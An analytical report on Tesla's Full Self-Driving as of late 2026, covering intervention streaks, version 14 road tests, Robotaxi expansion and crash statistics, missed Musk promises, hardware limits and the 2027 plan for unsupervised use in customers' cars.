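Basenor's *Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles* (2026), a post on an accessory seller's blog, reported that on August 10, 2026, Tesla highlighted a much more impressive figure of over 25,000 miles between driver interventions. The post did not define an intervention, and the only source it listed was a post by a Tesla fan account. The number almost certainly comes from one owner, David Moss. Internet Info Agency's *Tesla Owner Sets New Record* (2026) reported the same day that he had driven 25,000 miles without an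 intervention. Tesla has published no comparable average for its fleet.

Moss, who sells lidar equipment in Washington State, has better documentation than most people who claim such streaks. According to 金融界's *FSD连续行驶2万英里全程无接管，特斯拉车主达成新纪录* (2026), Omar Qazi, the Tesla blogger who also runs that fan account, created a database that reads data directly from Moss's car and records every takeover to within a tenth of a mile. Moss's first streak lasted 12,961 miles and ended in January 2026, when he took over in heavy snow in rural Wisconsin. The second included a 3,760-mile drive across Canada.

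At the tracker's average for version 14, a driver would expect about 13 critical disengagements in 25,000 miles. The chance of having none would be about three in a million, so luck is a poor explanation. Moss probably drives easier miles than the tracker's contributors do, or is slower to take over, or both. The car's counter resets if the driver brakes or steers, and Richman (2026), in *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved*, noted that Moss had to sit through large potholes and confusion in parking lots to keep his streak. A driver protecting a streak may hesitate when he should brake, and IT之家's *特斯拉车主FSD连续零干预行驶超4万公里创纪录* (2026) reported concern in the industry that such a game could itself be a safety risk.

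### Road tests of version 14

Reviewers' drives add detail that the tracker lacks. In Electrek's *I tested Tesla’s latest ‘mind blowing’ Full Self-Driving v14*, a longtime FSD user drove 125 miles on build 14.2.1.25. He found it smoother, more confident and more human than version 12, and he never had to take over for safety. He disengaged twice because the car didn't get into the correct lane in time. After passing, it often signaled and began to move back to the right, then returned to the left lane for no apparent reason.

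A drive of that length shows a lot about driving style but very little about safety. At the tracker's average for version 14, about 94 percent of 125-mile drives would have no critical disengagement. At the average for 13.2.9, 73 percent would still have none, so the reviewer could easily have had the same safe result with the older software.

Longer drives are more informative. In December 2025 Moss drove from Los Angeles to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, on version 14.2, covering 2,732 miles in two days and 20 hours without intervening. Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) presents the trip as a demonstration of reliability. At version 14's average, about one such trip in four would succeed, compared with one in a thousand at the average for 13.2.9. Even allowing for the many easy highway miles, this is reasonable evidence that the software had improved,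 but it is far from enough to show that the car could do without a driver. To be 95 percent confident of meeting Elluswamy's 700,000-mile bar, Tesla would need about 2.1 million miles without a critical event.

A single failure, however, can reveal a serious weakness. Soon after version 14 came out, Electrek collected reports of cars that repeatedly hit and released the brakes, or that pulled over at random, apparently because they mistook turn signals for emergency lights. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) describes a more dangerous case from August 2026. According to the driver, a car running build 14.3.7 did not stop at a railroad crossing while a train was passing, and nearly hit the train. One account isn't enough to show how often this happens, but if it is accurate, a car with no one ready to brake could have hit the train.

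## From supervised driving to unsupervised use in customers' cars

As of early December 2026, Tesla owners still have to supervise FSD. The company runs its own driverless cars in Texas and Florida and plans to let customers' cars join them in 2027.

### What has to change without a driver

If something goes wrong in a supervised car, the driver can take over. Without a driver, the car has to detect that a camera is blinded or a computer has failed, keep enough steering and braking to get out of traffic, and stop somewhere safe. The SAE standard calls a system Level 4 if it can do all this without human help within a limited area or set of conditions. NHTSA's visibility investigation suggests that FSD has had trouble even detecting a blinded camera in time.

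Unsupervised use would also require shifting legal responsibility away from owners, which Tesla has not done, according to Particle.news' *Tesla FSD Passes 10 Billion Miles With Consumer Autonomy Still Distant*. Holding owners responsible is defensible while they supervise, but it would be hard to blame someone asleep in the back seat if the car ran a red light. Tesla's share of the liability would depend on state law and the terms it offers.

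Rules for driverless cars also vary by place. Texas keeps a register of vehicles authorized to drive without a human. California requires permits, and its Department of Motor Vehicles requires data from companies whose systems go beyond Level 2. On Tesla's July 2026 earnings call, transcribed in StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, executives complained that state and city rules differ widely and opposed rules that prescribe a particular solution.

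### The promises since October 2024

Musk has predicted self-driving Teslas since at least 2013. The table covers the main promises since version 13 was in preparation.

| Date of promise | What Musk or Tesla promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Unsupervised FSD in Texas and California in 2025 | Texas in January 2026, in Tesla's own cars; not yet in California |
| January 2025 | A paid unsupervised service in Austin in June | Opened in June with a Tesla employee in each car |
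| April 2025 | Owners can sleep in their cars in many US cities by the end of 2025 | Not yet |
| April 2025 | Millions of fully autonomous Teslas in the second half of 2026 | Just over 1,300 Robotaxis by December |
| July 2025 | Robotaxi available to half the US population by the end of 2025 | Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area only |
| July 2025 | Unsupervised personal use in certain areas by the end of 2025 | Not yet |
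| July 2025 | Owners can add their cars to the Robotaxi fleet in 2026 | Now planned for the second quarter of 2027 |
| October 2025 | No safety drivers in large parts of Austin, and service in 8 to 10 metro areas, by the end of 2025 | Some Austin cars in January 2026; nine metro areas by November 2026 |
| January 2026 | Driverless cars in dozens of major cities by the end of 2026 | Eight metro areas by early December |

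Tesla has made clearer progress toward unsupervised driving in its own cars than in its customers'. It met the two October 2025 targets for its own cars, listed in VectorShift's summary of that quarter's earnings call, but did so late, the first within weeks and the second after about ten months. In July 2025, unsupervised use in customers' cars was supposedly five months away. Musk later said it would come no earlier than the fourth quarter of 2026. In October 2026, Tesla moved it to the second quarter of 2027, still five to eight months away.

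The closest Tesla has come to unsupervised use in a customer's car is a single delivery in June 2025. A new Model Y drove about 15 miles from the Austin factory to its buyer's apartment complex with nobody inside. Tesla then put the car back on the supervised software.

Musk has also talked about relaxing supervision before ending it. In November 2025 he told shareholders that Tesla would let drivers text at the wheel within a month or two. On December 4, in reply to a question about version 14.2.1, he said it already allowed this, depending on the surrounding traffic. He could only be speaking about how strictly the car monitors its driver, because nearly every US state bans texting while driving. A driver reading a phone is still responsible for the car but less able to step in.

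### Robotaxi as a test

Tesla planned to prove unsupervised driving in its own fleet first. In July 2025, Musk said the service first had to work with cars "fully under our control" (Fortune, 2025). This order is sensible because Tesla can choose the roads its fleet uses, maintain the cars and withdraw them if something goes wrong.

The service opened in Austin on June 22, 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Ys. A safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat with an emergency stop button. Some cars began carrying passengers without a monitor in January 2026. Tesla had planned to enter seven more cities in the first half of 2026, but only Dallas and Houston opened in time, both in April (*TSLA Q1 2026 Update*). Miami, Orlando and Tampa followed in July, and Fort Worth and San Antonio in November. On November 12, Tesla extended driverless service to 24 hours a day in all eight areas.

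Half or more of the Texas fleet are now Cybercabs, two-seaters without a steering wheel or pedals that entered service in September. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* cites a crowdsourced count of more than 1,300 Robotaxis in total. The Texas register alone listed 1,958 on December 4, but it includes authorized cars that aren't yet carrying passengers.

Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that the driverless cars keep to low-speed routes, largely stay off highways and avoid the harder parts of town. He describes most of the zones as small slices of their cities. That fits Orlando and Tampa, at about 25 square miles each, better than Austin, which had reached about 690. The eight driverless areas covered roughly 1,600 square miles in total in November, a little more than Rhode Island.

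In the Bay Area, every car in Tesla's service still has a human driver. Tesla says in its update for the second quarter of 2026 that the service uses FSD (Supervised) under a California permit for carrying passengers in chauffeured cars. Lambert says this is because Tesla doesn't want to give the state the data it requires from driverless operators. Since a driver supervises every trip, the miles driven there can't show how the cars would perform without one.

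Robotaxi's results would be most useful to customers if the software drove equally well everywhere. Tesla says it is building a general solution. On the October 2025 earnings call, transcribed in AlphaStreet's *Tesla Inc (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Musk said that millions of cars already on the road would become self-driving with a software update. But former employees told Reuters about mapping and training for specific routes.

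Such preparation is reasonable for a taxi service, and Waymo also maps its cities in detail. But if Tesla trains the software on the roads where it will be tested, a good record there is weaker evidence of how it would drive a customer's car in a town where Tesla hasn't prepared. The preparation can't be very slow, since Tesla opened Fort Worth and San Antonio a week apart. Nobody outside the company knows how much worse the software would do without it.

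### How far the cars have driven

Tesla's mileage figures are easy to confuse because some include supervised rides. According to CTV News, the company said in July 2026 that paying customers had traveled 2.5 million miles, only 380,000 of them without a monitor in the car. *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reports that the driverless total reached 1 million by September 3.

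Two totals then appeared around the October 21 earnings call, "nearly 2 million" miles and "over 3.3 million". The lower total is from Tesla's quarterly report. 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, gives it as almost 3.2 million kilometers as of September 30, the end of the third quarter. The higher total is probably from the day of the call, three weeks later. The total had roughly doubled during September, growing about 19 percent a week, and three more weeks at that pace would bring it to about 3.3 million.

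On December 2 Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari noted that it was unclear whether this included supervised driving. 每日经济新闻's *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务累计里程已超1000万英里* (2026) reports the figure as driverless mileage, although the Chinese term can also translate "autonomous". The growth rate is better evidence. Six more weeks of growth at 19 percent a week would turn 3.3 million miles into about 9.4 million, so 10 million driverless miles is plausible. If so, Tesla covered two-thirds of its driverless distance in those six weeks. Waymo had driven more than 220 million miles by the end of March.

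### What that mileage can show

Manually driven Teslas with active safety features have 0.76 major collisions per million miles on urban collector roads. At that rate, 3.3 million miles would bring about 2.5 major collisions (0.76 × 3.3). If collisions happen independently, a fleet with the same rate would have about an 8 percent chance (e^−2.5) of having none over that distance. A perfect record at that point would therefore have been encouraging, but not proof that the fleet was safer than human drivers.

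The table repeats the calculation for each of Tesla's totals.

| Date (2026) | Driverless miles | Major collisions expected at the manual rate | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 380,000 | 0.3 | 75% |
| September 3 | 1 million | 0.8 | 47% |
| September 30 | Nearly 2 million | 1.5 | 22% |
| October 21 | 3.3 million | 2.5 | 8% |
| December 2 | 10 million | 7.6 | 0.05% |

The mileage has therefore only just become large enough to be informative. If all 10 million miles were driverless, there would be only about a 2 percent chance of two or fewer major collisions at a rate of 0.76 per million miles. Even with so few collisions, the comparison would favor Tesla, because robotaxis avoid difficult roads and airbags deploy less often at low speed. People driving the same routes might also have fewer than 0.76 major collisions per million miles.

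At the average rate in the tracker's owners' logs for version 14, the 10 million miles would have included about 5,000 critical disengagements. If even a tenth of these had ended in serious crashes, those crashes would have been very hard to overlook. Either most critical disengagements would not have led to a crash, or Robotaxis do much better on their selected roads than owners' cars do elsewhere. Both are probably partly true.

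### The crashes on record

Tesla did not publish a crash count with its 10-million-mile announcement. Its last clear statement on crashes was in July, when Elluswamy said, "We have had zero notable incidents," according to Smart Cities Dive. He added that the only reports were of other vehicles hitting stationary Robotaxis. His statement covered just 380,000 driverless miles, and ordinary Tesla drivers would most likely have had no major collision over that distance either.

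Federal crash reports provide more information about the earlier, monitored service, and they are less favorable. By mid-January 2026, they included 14 Robotaxi crashes in Austin over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. American drivers have a police-reported crash about every 500,000 miles, or one about every 200,000 miles when unreported crashes are included. At the latter rate, they would have had about 4 crashes over the same distance as the Robotaxis.

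The true gap may be smaller. The mileage is extrapolated from paid miles, so it leaves out driving between passengers, and the crash count includes cases where another driver was at fault. Tesla also redacts the crash descriptions, so readers can't separate serious crashes from minor ones. But for almost all of that distance, a monitor was in the car and could stop it, so the figure reflects poorly on the software of the time. The figure can't be applied to the current fleet, which has newer software and has driven more than ten times as far.

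Robotaxis have also made errors that didn't cause crashes. Early passengers filmed them driving in the wrong lane, braking for no reason and dropping people off in intersections. In October 2026 news organizations reported that NHTSA was looking into allegations that the cars ignore school-zone speed limits, which a car can do many times before it hits anyone.

### Whether HW3 and HW4 are enough

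Starting in 2016, Musk said every new Tesla had the hardware for full self-driving. In January 2025 he conceded that HW3 would not be enough. In April 2026 he said again that HW3 cars cannot drive unsupervised, and offered owners an upgrade. The reduced v14 Lite software does not enable unsupervised driving on HW3.

Tesla has been slow to turn the offer into a plan. In autumn 2025, Electrek complained in *Tesla is finally launching FSD v14* that HW3 owners had not heard "even a hint" of one. A question about upgrades was among the five most popular that shareholders submitted for the October 2026 earnings call. Tesla skipped it, according to Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026).

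Musk says HW4 is sufficient for unsupervised driving. The main doubt is about redundancy. Tesla's computer has two processing chips, and the original plan was for either to be able to drive the car if the other failed. If the network grows until it needs both chips, there is no backup. Electrek argued in 2025 that HW4 was already close to full capacity without the necessary redundancy, and would prove insufficient, as HW3 had.

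Robotaxi is the best evidence for Musk's position. Its Model Ys use HW4 and now drive with nobody at the wheel in eight metro areas. Electrek had expected Tesla to need another three or four years to be reliable enough for a limited driverless service, but the first such rides began about four months later. Tesla may have accepted more risk than Electrek thought it should, but the hardware can do everyday driving.

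Redundancy matters when a component fails, and a few million miles in fairly new, company-maintained cars may include very few failures. Customers' cars will be older and more varied, and some will have dirty cameras, worn tires or a cheaply replaced windshield. Driving computers also break, as in the complaints about HW3 computers failing after the v14 Lite update. Tesla would have to show what an HW4 car does when its computer fails at speed and nobody is ready to take the wheel.

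### The plan for 2027

Another of the top shareholder questions in October 2026 was "When can we anticipate FSD unsupervised in customer cars?" Elluswamy, answering for Tesla, said the second quarter of 2027. Lambert reports that Elluswamy described owners adding their cars to the Robotaxi fleet that Tesla manages. A customer's car would therefore drive itself only where Robotaxi already operates.

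This is much less than Musk promised in 2025, when he spoke of sleeping in the car and waking up at the destination. An owner in Ohio would get nothing from it at first. An owner in Dallas could send the car out to earn money but would still have to supervise it on a trip to Oklahoma.

It is also a more credible plan than the earlier ones. Tesla could use roads it has already tested, under permissions it already holds, and take faulty cars out of service. Robotaxi's safety record would apply fairly directly, except that the condition of the cars could differ. Legal responsibility would be simpler too, since a company that dispatches a driverless taxi can hardly treat the car's absent owner as the driver.

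*Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that the first cars will be Model Ys with version 15. It also reports that Tesla has not explained the earnings or the insurance, which an owner would need to know before deciding whether to take part. Version 15 ran in Robotaxis before it went to early-access customers in November, so Tesla will have had some months of driverless experience with it by then.

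Tesla also said in October that the first Cybercabs might reach customers by the end of 2026. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, objects that buyers could not use them. A Model Y owner can keep driving if the 2027 date slips again, but a Cybercab has no controls for a human to use. NHTSA is auditing Tesla's own certification that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards. The agency sent 21 requests for information and gave the company until October 30 to answer.
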